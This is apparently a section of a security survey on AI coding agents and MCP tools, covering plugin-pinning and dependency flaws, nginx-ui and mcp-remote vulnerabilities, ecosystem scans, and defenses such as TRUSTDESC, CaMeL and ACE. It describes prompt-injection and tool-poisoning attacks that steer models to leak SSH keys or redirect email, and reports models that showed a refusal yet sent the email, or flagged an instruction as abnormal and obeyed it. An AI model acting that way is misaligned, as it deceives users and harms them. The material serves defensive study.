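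A plugin marketplace is a catalogue file. Each entry gives the address of a plugin's repository and can include a commit hash. A pinned installation should go like this:

1. A reviewer reads the plugin's code at one commit, and the marketplace records the hash.
2. The user's agent downloads the repository and asks Git for the commit with that hash.
3. Git puts the code in a folder on the user's machine.
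4. The agent checks which commit is in the folder and stops if it isn't the pinned one.
5. The agent loads the plugin.

Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all left out the fourth step. This usually makes no difference, because Git delivers the commit that the agent requested. But Git also accepts requests that use names chosen by the repository's owner. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a malicious owner could set up the repository so that the agent's request led to different code. The agent would then install that code and report that it had installed the pinned commit. The attack on Gemini CLI was different because it made its request in a slightly different way.

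Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes a one-line fix that checks which commit is in the folder after the download and aborts unless it matches the pin. Four separately built products lacked this check, which suggests that their developers assumed a successful request for the pinned commit meant the folder contained it.

The marketplaces could not fix this themselves because the agent processes the pin on the user's machine. AIR notes that a marketplace could accept only plugins from hosting sites that forbid the misleading names, which in practice means GitHub. That would exclude other sites that the agents officially support, and it would not protect Gemini CLI.

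### How serious the flaw was

AIR rates the flaw as high severity and calls it zero-click remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run programs on the victim's machine without the victim doing anything. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that was already installed.

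The attacker first needed control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that this could come from a malicious author, a stolen account or a change of owner. Such takeovers are realistic. In earlier research that AIR calls SkillJacking, they gave control over 925 skills used by 134,000 agents, by AIR's own count.

AIR's remark about GitHub implies a narrower risk than its claim that anyone who installs marketplace plugins with one of the four agents is exposed. If GitHub rejects the misleading names, users of Claude Code, Codex and Copilot were in danger only from plugins hosted elsewhere. The "millions of agents" in the title of AIR's post probably reflects how many people use the four products, and far fewer would have had a plugin that an attacker could replace. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and reports that customers who used them were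 not affected.

The only exploits Trent describes are demonstrations that AIR built in May. But a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none took place, because an agent that installed the wrong code would have recorded a normal installation.

The developers have published little that would help users judge the risk. Digital Matters cites The Hacker News as reporting on September 18 that none of the four companies had issued a security advisory. The flaw also had no CVE number, the identifier that security software uses to track known flaws. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the companies' public pages on September 27 and found no advisory or CVE number either:

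| Agent | Status in late September 2026 | What the developer had published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 (June 16) | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Notice that consumer users were moving to Antigravity CLI |

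AIR had told all four companies in June, so people who kept Claude Code up to date had the fix three months before the flaw became public. Copilot users were worse off. Digital Matters points out that GitHub's documentation describes a pinned installation as immune to changes in the repository's branches, which AIR's findings contradict.

For agents without a fix, Digital Matters recommends controlling who can add plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pins refer to. Trent recommends turning off automatic updates where the check is incomplete. This protects installed plugins, but a new installation could still fetch the wrong code.

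### Corelight's tests of pinned servers

A host that verifies the commit can be sure of the tool's own code, but most of the code a tool runs comes from its dependencies. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, November 2026) reported tests by James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight. Lagermann followed the MCP servers on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab, where the configuration pinned each server to an exact release, package version or commit.

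One of these servers ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the package that handles encryption, one that handles login tokens, and the MCP software kit.

The cause was uvx, a common launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. Lagermann found that one community server's project had a lockfile with hashes, but that uvx did not use it. Instead, uvx read the project's general list of requirements and chose versions of roughly 60 packages from PyPI each time it rebuilt the server's environment, while the server's own version number stayed the same.

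The assistant on the workstation started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from a stored copy rather than a new build. The store still held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

The rate matters because a hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours before someone removes it. Suppose that a server rebuilds every 48 hours and always takes the newest version of a package, and that a malicious version stays up for four hours. If the timing is random, the chance that the server installs it is

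4 ÷ 48 ≈ 8%

A company with 100 such workstations, each rebuilding on its own schedule, could expect about eight infections. A server that installs from a lockfile made before the hijack would not fetch the malicious version.

Attackers already target these packages. Zorz reports that in June 2026 a variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. The servers on Corelight's workstation would have been valuable targets because in one week they made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and any of their dependencies would have run with the same access.

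Lagermann then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry without fixing their versions. Some of these 23 do so at every launch. The others do so only when someone installs them or builds an image (a ready-made copy of the whole environment), so they have far fewer chances to pick up a hijacked package. The sample is small and not random, so the share among all MCP servers could be quite different. Lagermann told Zorz that every administrator he had asked was using at least one server with the problem, but did not say how many he had asked.

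The tests also showed that full pinning works. Corelight fixed five servers to a commit, installed each one once from a lockfile with hashes, turned off update checks, and started the servers directly instead of through the launcher. Over two weeks the assistants started them 457 times, and no server's list of packages changed. At the earlier rate, one server without full pinning would have been rebuilt about seven times in that period.

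Lagermann notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that distribute them. One company that runs an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for the problem, and one vendor is repackaging its server.

### A remote server behind a fixed address

Corelight could freeze those five servers because their code ran on its own machine. With a remote server, the user can pin only an address. Red Hat points out that the server's owner can change what it returns without a commit, a review or an automated test. A plugin may therefore match its pinned hash while the MCP server named in its configuration behaves differently than it did when reviewed. AIR's brand-landingpage skill had the same weakness in its link to a web page.

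A host can still detect some changes by storing a hash of each tool's description, as Invariant recommended after its calculator experiment. But an honest correction would change the hash just as an attack would, so someone would have to review every change.

Signed tool definitions would reduce that work. The signer uses a private key to sign the exact name, description and input schema, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. If the definition changes, the old signature is no longer valid, but the host can accept the new definition without another review if the same signer has signed it.

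The protection a signature gives depends on who holds the private key. If the supplier signs, an attacker who takes over the server but not the key can't change the description unnoticed, but a dishonest supplier can sign a malicious version. If an independent reviewer signs, as in ClawHub's proposal for signing skills, a dishonest supplier has to get the new text past the reviewer first. Either way, the signature covers only the definition, so, like a stored hash, it can't reveal a change in the server's code.

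Signatures also help only if the host rejects definitions that fail the check. Shaikh and Montaruli tested 12 configurations, and none of them checked tool descriptions, so signing the definitions would have made no difference in those cases.

### A pinned version keeps its flaws

Even when pinning works as intended, it also blocks fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them important for security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. This happened because the lockfile reproduced the versions that the project's maintainers had last recorded.

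Someone therefore has to keep updating the pins. Lagermann told Zorz that he checks for known flaws every night in the servers he maintains and updates any affected server the next morning. He advises other users to follow the update recommendations of each server's maintainers. A security company with a handful of servers can realistically do this, but few people who install a tool for their own use will.

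Following the maintainers' advice also works only if they announce their security fixes. Claude Code 2.1.179 fixed Plugin4Shell, but none of the nine entries in its release notes mentioned the plugin check. They covered matters such as dropped connections and scrolling. An administrator who had pinned Claude Code itself and read the notes before each update would have seen no security reason to install that version.

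## nginx-ui and mcp-remote: insecure tools from honest developers

Pinning and signing help users get the code that a developer meant to publish, but they don't protect against mistakes in that code. Security researchers found critical mistakes in two widely used programs from honest developers, and exploiting them didn't depend on how a model behaved. nginx-ui, which manages web servers, let strangers use its MCP tools. mcp-remote, which connects hosts to remote MCP servers, let a hostile server run commands on the user's machine.

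### nginx-ui: a missing login check

nginx is a popular web server, a program that answers requests for a website and often passes them to other systems behind it. nginx-ui is an open-source web interface for managing nginx. Its developers added an MCP server so that administrators could ask an assistant to change the configuration. Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, counted 12 tools, seven of which can make changes, such as editing the configuration or restarting nginx.

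The MCP server uses two web addresses. A host opens a session at the first and sends its tool calls to the second. According to the maintainers' advisory on GitHub, *GHSA-H6C2-X2M2-MWHF* (2026), the first address required a login and checked the caller's network address against a list of permitted ones. The second checked only the list. The list was empty by default, and nginx-ui allowed every caller when it was empty.

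Anyone who could reach nginx-ui over the network could attack the organization running it by sending tool calls directly. The attack involved no model, so it worked even if the organization wasn't running an agent. A single call could add a configuration and make nginx load it immediately. An attacker could use this to route the site's traffic through another machine and collect passwords, or to take the site offline.

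NVD's *CVE-2026-33032 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, describes an attack that needs no login. In practice, the attacker also needed a session number, and opening a session required a secret. The Hacker News (2026) explains that attackers could get the secret through a second flaw, CVE-2026-27944, which let anyone download and decrypt a full backup from versions before 2.3.3. According to Pluto, 2.3.3 was the last version with the MCP flaw, so an attacker would have needed another way to learn the secret on that version.

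Pluto found 2,689 copies of nginx-ui on the public internet by searching for the program's icon. The icon does not show the version, so the count may include patched copies. The search missed copies on internal networks, which an intruder inside the network could reach.

Recorded Future's *March 2026 CVE Landscape* lists the flaw among 31 that attackers exploited that month. Singapore's government cybersecurity agency, CSA, urged users to update immediately in its alert *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* (2026). The Hacker News reported that nothing was known about the attacks, so the number of victims is unknown.

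Pluto reported the flaw on March 4, and the maintainers released a fix in version 2.3.4 on March 15. They added the missing login check and an automated test that both addresses reject callers who haven't logged in. The public records made it hard to tell which versions were safe. Two weeks after the fix, NVD listed no available patch and marked versions up to 2.3.5 as affected. GitHub's entry gives 1.99 as the last affected version. That error is more dangerous than NVD's, because security software that relied on it would have treated the vulnerable 2.x versions as safe. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, advised users to avoid the uncertainty by installing 2.3.6.

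Pluto argues that this kind of mistake is easy to make when developers add MCP to an existing application. The new addresses give access to the application's most powerful functions, but its login checks don't automatically cover them. Pluto found other MCP servers that protected only the first address, and some whose documentation described security settings that the code never checked.

### mcp-remote: a login address that could run commands

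With mcp-remote, the server is the attacker and the user is the victim. Early hosts such as Claude Desktop could connect only to MCP servers on the same machine. mcp-remote runs on the user's machine and relays messages between the host and a server elsewhere. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes how a hostile server could exploit it:

1. The user adds the server's address to the host's settings, and the host starts mcp-remote.
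2. mcp-remote contacts the server, which replies that the user has to log in.
3. mcp-remote asks where the login page is. An honest server returns a web address, but a hostile one returns text that contains a command.
4. mcp-remote tells the operating system to open this text in a browser, without checking that it is an ordinary web address.
5. On Windows, the request goes through PowerShell, a program for running commands, which runs the attacker's command.

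On Macs and Linux machines, JFrog could start programs but had less control over what they did. It thought further research might give an attacker full control there too.

The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10 and lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected. GitHub's *GHSA-6xpm-ggf7-wc3p* (2025) gives 0.1.16 as the first fixed version.

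The attacker could be the server's owner or someone who had taken it over. If the connection was unencrypted, someone on the user's local network could also change the server's reply. JFrog advised users who couldn't update to connect only to trusted servers over encrypted connections. Encryption stops the attacker on the local network, but neither precaution helps if someone takes over a trusted server.

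The command runs while the host is still connecting, before the model has received the server's tool list, so neither a cautious model nor an approval dialog would stop it.

Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* reports more than 437,000 downloads of mcp-remote. As with postmark-mcp, the number of downloads is not the number of users, and only people who connected to a hostile server or over a compromised connection were in danger. MITRE's record includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw. CISA made the assessment on July 9, 2025, the day the record was published, so it does not cover later attacks. JFrog's claim that this was the first time anyone achieved full control "in a real-world scenario" refers to its own demonstration, which opened the Windows calculator.

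### How common are flawed MCP servers?

For a large early survey, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 entries from six registries in June and July 2025. They chose large registries that display all their servers and accept user submissions, and added npm, where they kept only packages that depend on an MCP software kit.

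They then scanned the code of servers from the four registries that link to code stored elsewhere. Their program, MCPInspect, looks for places where a tool's input reaches a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database. It flagged 833 servers. Dividing this by 67,057 would understate the problem, because MCPInspect could extract tools from only about 31,000 entries:

833 ÷ 31,058 ≈ 2.7%

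The paper calls the 31,058 "extracted tools" but treats them as servers when it calculates percentages. Some servers also appear more than once, so the share is approximate. Li and Gao read the code of 41 flagged servers and judged 37 (90%) truly vulnerable.

Their scan of tool descriptions flagged 18 servers, most of them demonstrations published for teaching or research. This fits Kraishan's later scan, which found no openly poisoned descriptions.

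Kraishan's corrected figure of about 7.6% for high-severity weaknesses is higher mainly because it includes missing login checks. Kraishan labeled 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% correct. For command injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a command, only 7 of 42 findings were correct. Kraishan's scanner matched text patterns, while MCPInspect also checked whether the flaw was inside a tool, which probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. Neither scan tested whether an attack would work.

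*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) provides stronger confirmation. It ran a scanner called SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, which produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. The researchers tested 150 reports from a subset of 100 servers in a sandbox and confirmed 124. One server can have many reports, so the total is not a count of vulnerable servers.

Two other studies tested servers running on the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without logging in. This is not always a flaw, since a public weather service may not need a login. But the researchers examined some of the open servers and found one that exposed real sensitive information.

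*Exposed by Design* (2026) found 640 live servers in July 2026 through eleven sources, including registries and internet search engines. The researchers tested 414 of them and found 68 flaws serious enough to report. They also found 687 tools that could run shell commands without any access control. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of logging in, but they were not necessarily all open. In the study of 7,973 servers, about 70% did not use OAuth, and many of those required a key instead.

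| Study | Servers examined | Main result | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | About 31,000, from code | 833 flagged | 37 of 41 correct when read by hand |
| Kraishan | 14,353, from code | 11.1% with a high-severity finding, about 7.6% corrected | 165 of 294 findings correct when read by hand |
| *Agent Smith in Action* | 10,121 | 27,123 reports | 124 of 150 worked in a sandbox |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414, live | 68 reportable flaws | Found by testing the running servers |

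*Exposed by Design* found that 41.6% of the confirmed live servers disappeared within three days, between two rounds of measurement. A flaw on such a server may be gone before anyone can report it.

Official records cover far fewer cases. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and kept 24 as real MCP flaws, in servers, hosts' connection software and software development kits. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started with 116 records from the same month, February 2026, and kept 35, even though it counted only flaws in open-source servers. Searching is difficult because the acronym MCP has other meanings, and the two papers evidently also used different criteria for what to include.

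In the first of these collections, most entries are command injection, path traversal (getting a tool to open files outside its permitted folder) or other ways of running an attacker's code. Kraishan found missing login checks far more often. Researchers may be more likely to request a CVE number for a flaw that gives an attacker full control, so CVE records are a poor guide to which flaws are most common.

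### Shadowing tests in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline

Li and Gao also tested whether one server could misuse another server's tools. They used a shadowing attack like Invariant's, which redirects the user's email. They ran it in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in Claude Desktop with Sonnet 4. They tested each combination five times, enough to show that an attack can work but too few to measure its success rate precisely.

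The attack succeeded in most settings in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, where the only failure Li and Gao note was with GPT-4o in Windsurf. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the email, but in other runs it displayed a refusal and sent the email anyway. Every host except Cline hid the details of the call by default, so users saw only a confirmation that the email had been sent.

In a related test, Li and Gao used a malicious tool's description to make the model call a tool from another server. This worked in 60% of runs, averaged over the ten combinations of host and model, and in 74% when they put the instruction in a false error message instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified an instruction as abnormal but followed it anyway.

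Cursor also had a flaw that could send a call to the wrong server even if no one had manipulated the model. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always ran the first one in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. Li and Gao reported this to Cursor, which classified it as a functional issue.

### What an agent adds to an ordinary flaw

Missing login checks and command injection are old problems, and the attacks on nginx-ui and mcp-remote needed no model. But agents can make other flaws easier to exploit, because the model often writes a tool's inputs using text from strangers. Li and Gao give the example of a charting tool that runs part of its input as code. The flaw would be a minor risk if only the user could write that input. But if the user asks an agent to chart figures from a web page, the page's author could include text that the model copies into the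 tool's input, and the tool would run it on the user's machine. The page's author doesn't need to connect to the tool, so keeping it off the internet wouldn't prevent this attack.

Agents also often have access to several accounts. The owner of a malicious weather tool can't log in to the user's database, but a database tool from another supplier can. If the weather tool's description leads the model to send a harmful query, a flaw in the database tool may let the attacker do more than that tool was meant to allow. Reviewing each tool separately can miss such combinations. In *Agent Smith in Action*, 19 of the confirmed flaws involved a chain of tools, and the researchers could not reproduce any of them by calling only the last tool in the chain.

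Often nobody checks a query before it runs, so a strange one can go unnoticed. The hosts that Li and Gao studied ask for confirmation by default but also offer an auto-run mode that skips it. With auto-run on, an attacker's input can reach a flawed tool before the user can read it.

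## TRUSTDESC and CaMeL: checking descriptions and limiting actions

When nobody reads a tool call before it runs, the software around the model has to prevent harm. TRUSTDESC and CaMeL both try to do this for tools from unvetted suppliers. TRUSTDESC discards the supplier's description and generates a new one from the tool's code. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan in advance, so text the agent reads later can't add actions.

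### How TRUSTDESC writes a description

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) argues that a host should never treat a supplier's description as trusted input, because the code is a better guide to what the tool does. The system targets both openly malicious instructions and descriptions that only exaggerate. In one real example, the description of a code-documentation tool promises the "highest quality" results and urges the model to use it for anything related to code. This description contains no malicious instructions for a scanner to detect, but it may lead a model to choose the tool even when the user has asked for a competitor.

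TRUSTDESC works in three stages:

1. It finds the relevant code. Many servers offer several tools that share code, so TRUSTDESC locates the function that starts the chosen tool and follows every call from there. A language model then cuts out the parts this tool can never reach. Otherwise, a paper-search tool that shares code with an unused filter might get a description that promises filtering by year.
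2. It writes a draft. A language model summarizes the remaining code, lists what the tool can do and defines its inputs.
3. It tests the draft. A model turns each testable statement into a small task, an agent carries out the task with the tool, and another model compares the record of the run with the statement. TRUSTDESC removes statements that fail, along with any that it can't test. One draft wrongly stated that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to formulas. The test run ended in an error, and the final description tells the model to include the sign.

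An attacker who knows about this process can put misleading text in the code. TRUSTDESC therefore deletes all comments before writing the draft, cuts the names of functions and variables to 20 characters, and has a language model remove promotional words such as "best" from those names. It relies on existing prompt injection filters to catch explicit commands in the code. Ye and colleagues list no steps for other text in the code, such as error messages, so this text may remain a weak point.

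### Attacks stopped, task success and cost

Ye and colleagues collected seven poisoned tools from public sources, five with malicious instructions and two with exaggerated claims. They read the new descriptions and found none of the harmful text, and did not rerun the attacks. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising because the supplier's wording never reaches the model.

The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash play an attacker who renames functions and variables to make a copy of a tool more attractive than the original. If the new names had no effect, an agent would pick the copy about half the time. Over 15 rounds, the copy's share varied between 44.7% and 67.4% with no upward trend. But a real attacker could publish the version from the best round, and the researchers tested only for a trend, not whether that version's advantage was more than chance.

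The new descriptions were at least as useful as the old ones. On 208 tasks with 52 tools, an agent succeeded 84.1% of the time with the suppliers' descriptions and 87.7% with TRUSTDESC's, averaged over the four models used to write TRUSTDESC's versions. The researchers based half of the tasks on the generated descriptions, which may have favored them. Still, the agent succeeded on 11 to 14 tasks only with the new text, and on at most two only with the supplier's. Many of the suppliers' descriptions were poor, and seven of the 52 tools came with no explanation of their inputs.

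Generating a description cost $0.013 and took 26 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cost $0.106 and took 52 seconds. This is a one-time cost for each version of a tool. Using the full descriptions raised the cost of running tasks by 0.3%.

Accurate descriptions steered agents away from insecure tools less effectively than from tools with missing features. When an agent could choose between a tool and a copy without its security checks, it chose the insecure copy 41.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected by chance. It chose copies with a missing feature only 18.8% of the time. The descriptions evidently conveyed a tool's features better than its security.

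### Comparing the description with the code

A host can also keep the supplier's description and check whether it matches the code. In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026), Song, Dai and Tao have a language model summarize the code, compare the summary with the description, and flag the tool if the description contains an action that the code doesn't support. They tested this in November 2026 on 377 poisoned and 126 harmless tools. Invariant's calculator should fail the check, because nothing in its code needs the user's SSH key.

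The researchers compared their method with detectors that read only the description:

| Detector | Reads the code | Poisoned tools missed | Harmless tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with Qwen3-14B | Yes | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| Comparison with Qwen3-8B | Yes | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Comparison with Phi-4 | Yes | 3.7% | 31.0% |
| Comparison with Mistral-7B | Yes | 56.2% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-8B asked to find injections | No | 0% | 91.3% |
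| PromptArmor | No | 60.7% | 1.6% |
| DataSentinel (large) | No | 75.1% | 0.8% |

The two rows for Qwen3-8B give the best evidence that the code helps. The model flagged almost everything without the code. When given the code and a different prompt, it flagged fewer than a tenth of the harmless tools and still caught most of the poisoned ones. The method depends heavily on the model, though. Vicuna-7B, an older model, missed 98.1% of the poisoned tools.

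The best version was right in 93.8% of cases. The paper's error analysis gives slightly different counts from its table, with 16 missed attacks (4.2%) and 15 false alarms (11.9%). Fourteen of the false alarms came from descriptions of functionality that the benchmark's simplified code lacked. In two of the missed attacks, the poisoned description disrupted the checking model, which then produced no usable verdict.

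As with skill scanners, most alerts in a real registry would be false, because openly poisoned descriptions are very rare there. TRUSTDESC avoids this problem by replacing every description, so it doesn't have to decide which suppliers are dishonest.

### Harmful code and remote tools

Both methods assume the code itself is harmless. Ye and colleagues leave malicious code to antivirus programs and code scanners. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their check would pass a tool whose description openly states that it does something harmful.

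With postmark-mcp, a description generated from the code might have mentioned the blind copy to a fixed address, and a careful user could then have rejected the tool. But TRUSTDESC drops statements that it can't confirm by running the tool, and postmark-mcp returned a success message that didn't mention the copy, so the final description could have been accurate and still left out the theft. Testing the tool would also have run the harmful code.

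Neither method works for a remote tool, because the host can't read the code on someone else's server. Even if the supplier publishes the code, the host can't tell whether the server runs that version. This excludes a large part of the market. Ye and colleagues randomly sampled 20 MCP servers and had to drop eight because they were remote or required a paid account. For the same reason, neither method would work for the bank-details server in Microsoft's invoice scenario.

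### CaMeL: one email, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It limits what an agent can do after reading malicious text, so its protection does not depend on detecting that text. It builds on a design Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted material. Willison welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after two and a half years of little progress on prompt injection.

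*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together. A *privileged model* reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads emails, web pages or other tool output. A *quarantined model* reads such material and returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address, but it can't call tools. An *interpreter* runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It labels each value with its source and the people who may read it, and before each call it checks these labels against a rule for the tool.

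Suppose a user asks an agent to send the sales report to the address in Ann's latest email, but an attacker wrote that email under Ann's name. It contains a false address and an instruction to forward the whole inbox.

1. The privileged model writes a plan with four steps: fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract an address, open the report, and send the report to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its contents as untrusted.
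3. The quarantined model reads the email. Even if it tries to follow the instruction to forward the inbox, it has no tool for doing so, and the plan has no such step. It returns the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email. It opens the report and labels it as readable only by the sales team.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the rule for the email tool, which allows private documents to go only to people who may read them. The attacker is not one of them, so the interpreter refuses the call.

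The fixed plan stops the forwarding but not the false address. Without the rule in the last step, the report would go to the attacker. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm a sensitive action instead of blocking it, but then the outcome depends on whether the user reads the address.

The same rule can block honest requests. If Ann has really moved to a new address that the company's records don't list yet, the interpreter can't distinguish her email from the attacker's. Someone also has to write a rule for every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) warns that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

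### Results on AgentDojo and later tests

The original tests of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack, and 35 goals for attackers who hide instructions in tool outputs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the attacks, and Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of the tasks. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models resist many of the benchmark's attacks without added defenses.

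In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested a system of several agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialized agents and added a coordinating agent that passes work to them. The table gives the attack success rate without CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent, and with multi-CaMeL, their extended version:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
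|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules on tool calls, so these figures show the effect of the fixed plan alone. GPT-5.5's score without CaMeL is probably due more to the age of the attacks than to the model, and the researchers caution against reading it as general immunity.

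All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL used the messages between agents. In one demonstration, a user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database entry contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent never reads the entry, but its plan inserts the summary into a message to the agent that handles notifications. That agent treats the message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the attacker's instruction and adds an email to the plan. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately, and its interpreter blocks tool output from the instructions.

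Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output.

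CaMeLoT, from September 2026, addresses the waste when an interpreter refuses a call halfway through a long plan. It checks the plan before any tool runs. A typical rule is

always: if the plan sends a direct message, the recipient is trusted

where a value computed from several others takes the label of the least trusted one. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the privileged model an example of how, and the model tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as getting human approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. It could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security rules for AgentDojo's tools. The others depend at least partly on facts that only emerge during the run, such as who has access to a shared file.

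Nikolaou and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT completed 51. Both blocked 17 legitimate tasks. Another 22 failed in both systems because the model wrote a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planner might fix those failures, but it would not change what the rules forbid.

An attacker can also influence choices within a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model writes a plan with many branches, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. An attacker can't add a branch, but an advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to a malicious site. The researchers call this branch steering. Their system kept at most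 57% of the performance of leading models.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), another successor to CaMeL, presents an interpreter with a mathematical proof of its information-flow rules and reports gaps in CaMeL's defenses. The paper tests the interpreter only on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### What CaMeL assumes about tools

The attackers CaMeL considers write emails, web pages and database entries. A hostile tool supplier has more influence, because the privileged model needs to know which tools exist. Peters-Gill and colleagues list tool descriptions among the trusted information that determines the plan. They also had to add each tool's exact output format to the descriptions. If suppliers write the descriptions, their text goes straight to the one model CaMeL is supposed to keep away from untrusted text.

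Invariant's calculator could therefore still attack an agent that uses CaMeL. Its description might lead the privileged model to write a plan that reads the SSH key and passes it to the calculator. The interpreter would run this plan unless a rule barred the calculator from receiving private files.

Tool shadowing might be even harder to stop. If a poisoned description leads the privileged model to write the attacker's address into the plan, the address doesn't come from an email or another tool's output. CaMeLoT, for instance, labels fixed values in the plan as trusted, so a rule requiring a trusted recipient would let the message through. A rule limiting who may read the contents could still stop a private document from being sent, but not an ordinary message that has no limit on its readers.

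One solution is to treat descriptions as untrusted from the start. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for a system that does this. Once the agent has read the descriptions, the system revokes every tool except the one that sends mail to the recipient the user chose. The poisoned call and the redirected email both fail, and the user's email still goes out. But the proof assumes the attacker's calls are separate from the user's, whereas in both of Invariant's experiments the attack changed a call the user had asked for.

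CaMeL could also use descriptions from TRUSTDESC, so that the supplier's wording never reaches the privileged model. This would help with local tools whose code is available and harmless, but not with remote tools.

### When a tool in the plan is the attacker

A malicious tool that the plan legitimately uses can misuse the data it receives and return false results. CaMeL's rules can limit which data the tool gets, and the fixed plan prevents the tool's results from adding new calls. But the interpreter can't monitor what happens inside the tool, so CaMeL would not have stopped postmark-mcp's blind copies.

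This limit is explicit in some later designs. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) assumes that the model may obey every attack, but it treats the tools' code as trusted, so compromised tools are outside its scope.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a supplier may control a tool's description, code and output. In its example, a user wants to know the fare between two streets, and two ride services offer tools. One tool's description contains an instruction to leave out the competitor. An earlier defense called IsolateGPT ran each tool in isolation but still trusted the descriptions when planning, so the user saw only the attacker's fare.

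ACE plans before it reads any tool description. A model uses only the user's request to invent the tools it would need, such as one that loads a document and one that summarizes text, and writes a plan that uses them. A second step matches each imagined tool with installed ones, considering one pair at a time so that one tool's description can't affect the assessment of another. ACE then checks that the plan doesn't send data to a tool that lacks the necessary clearance, and prefers the combination of tools that needs the least access. Each tool runs in its own container, an isolated environment with limited permissions. No language model reads the tools' output as part of its prompt.

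In 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, the older benchmark that hides instructions in tool outputs, none of the attackers' tools ran. Li, Mallick and colleagues' own three attacks failed too, including the one on the competing ride service. The best pair of models completed 75.2% of the users' tasks. GPT-4o alone completed only 47.2%, mostly because the tools it imagined often didn't match the installed ones.

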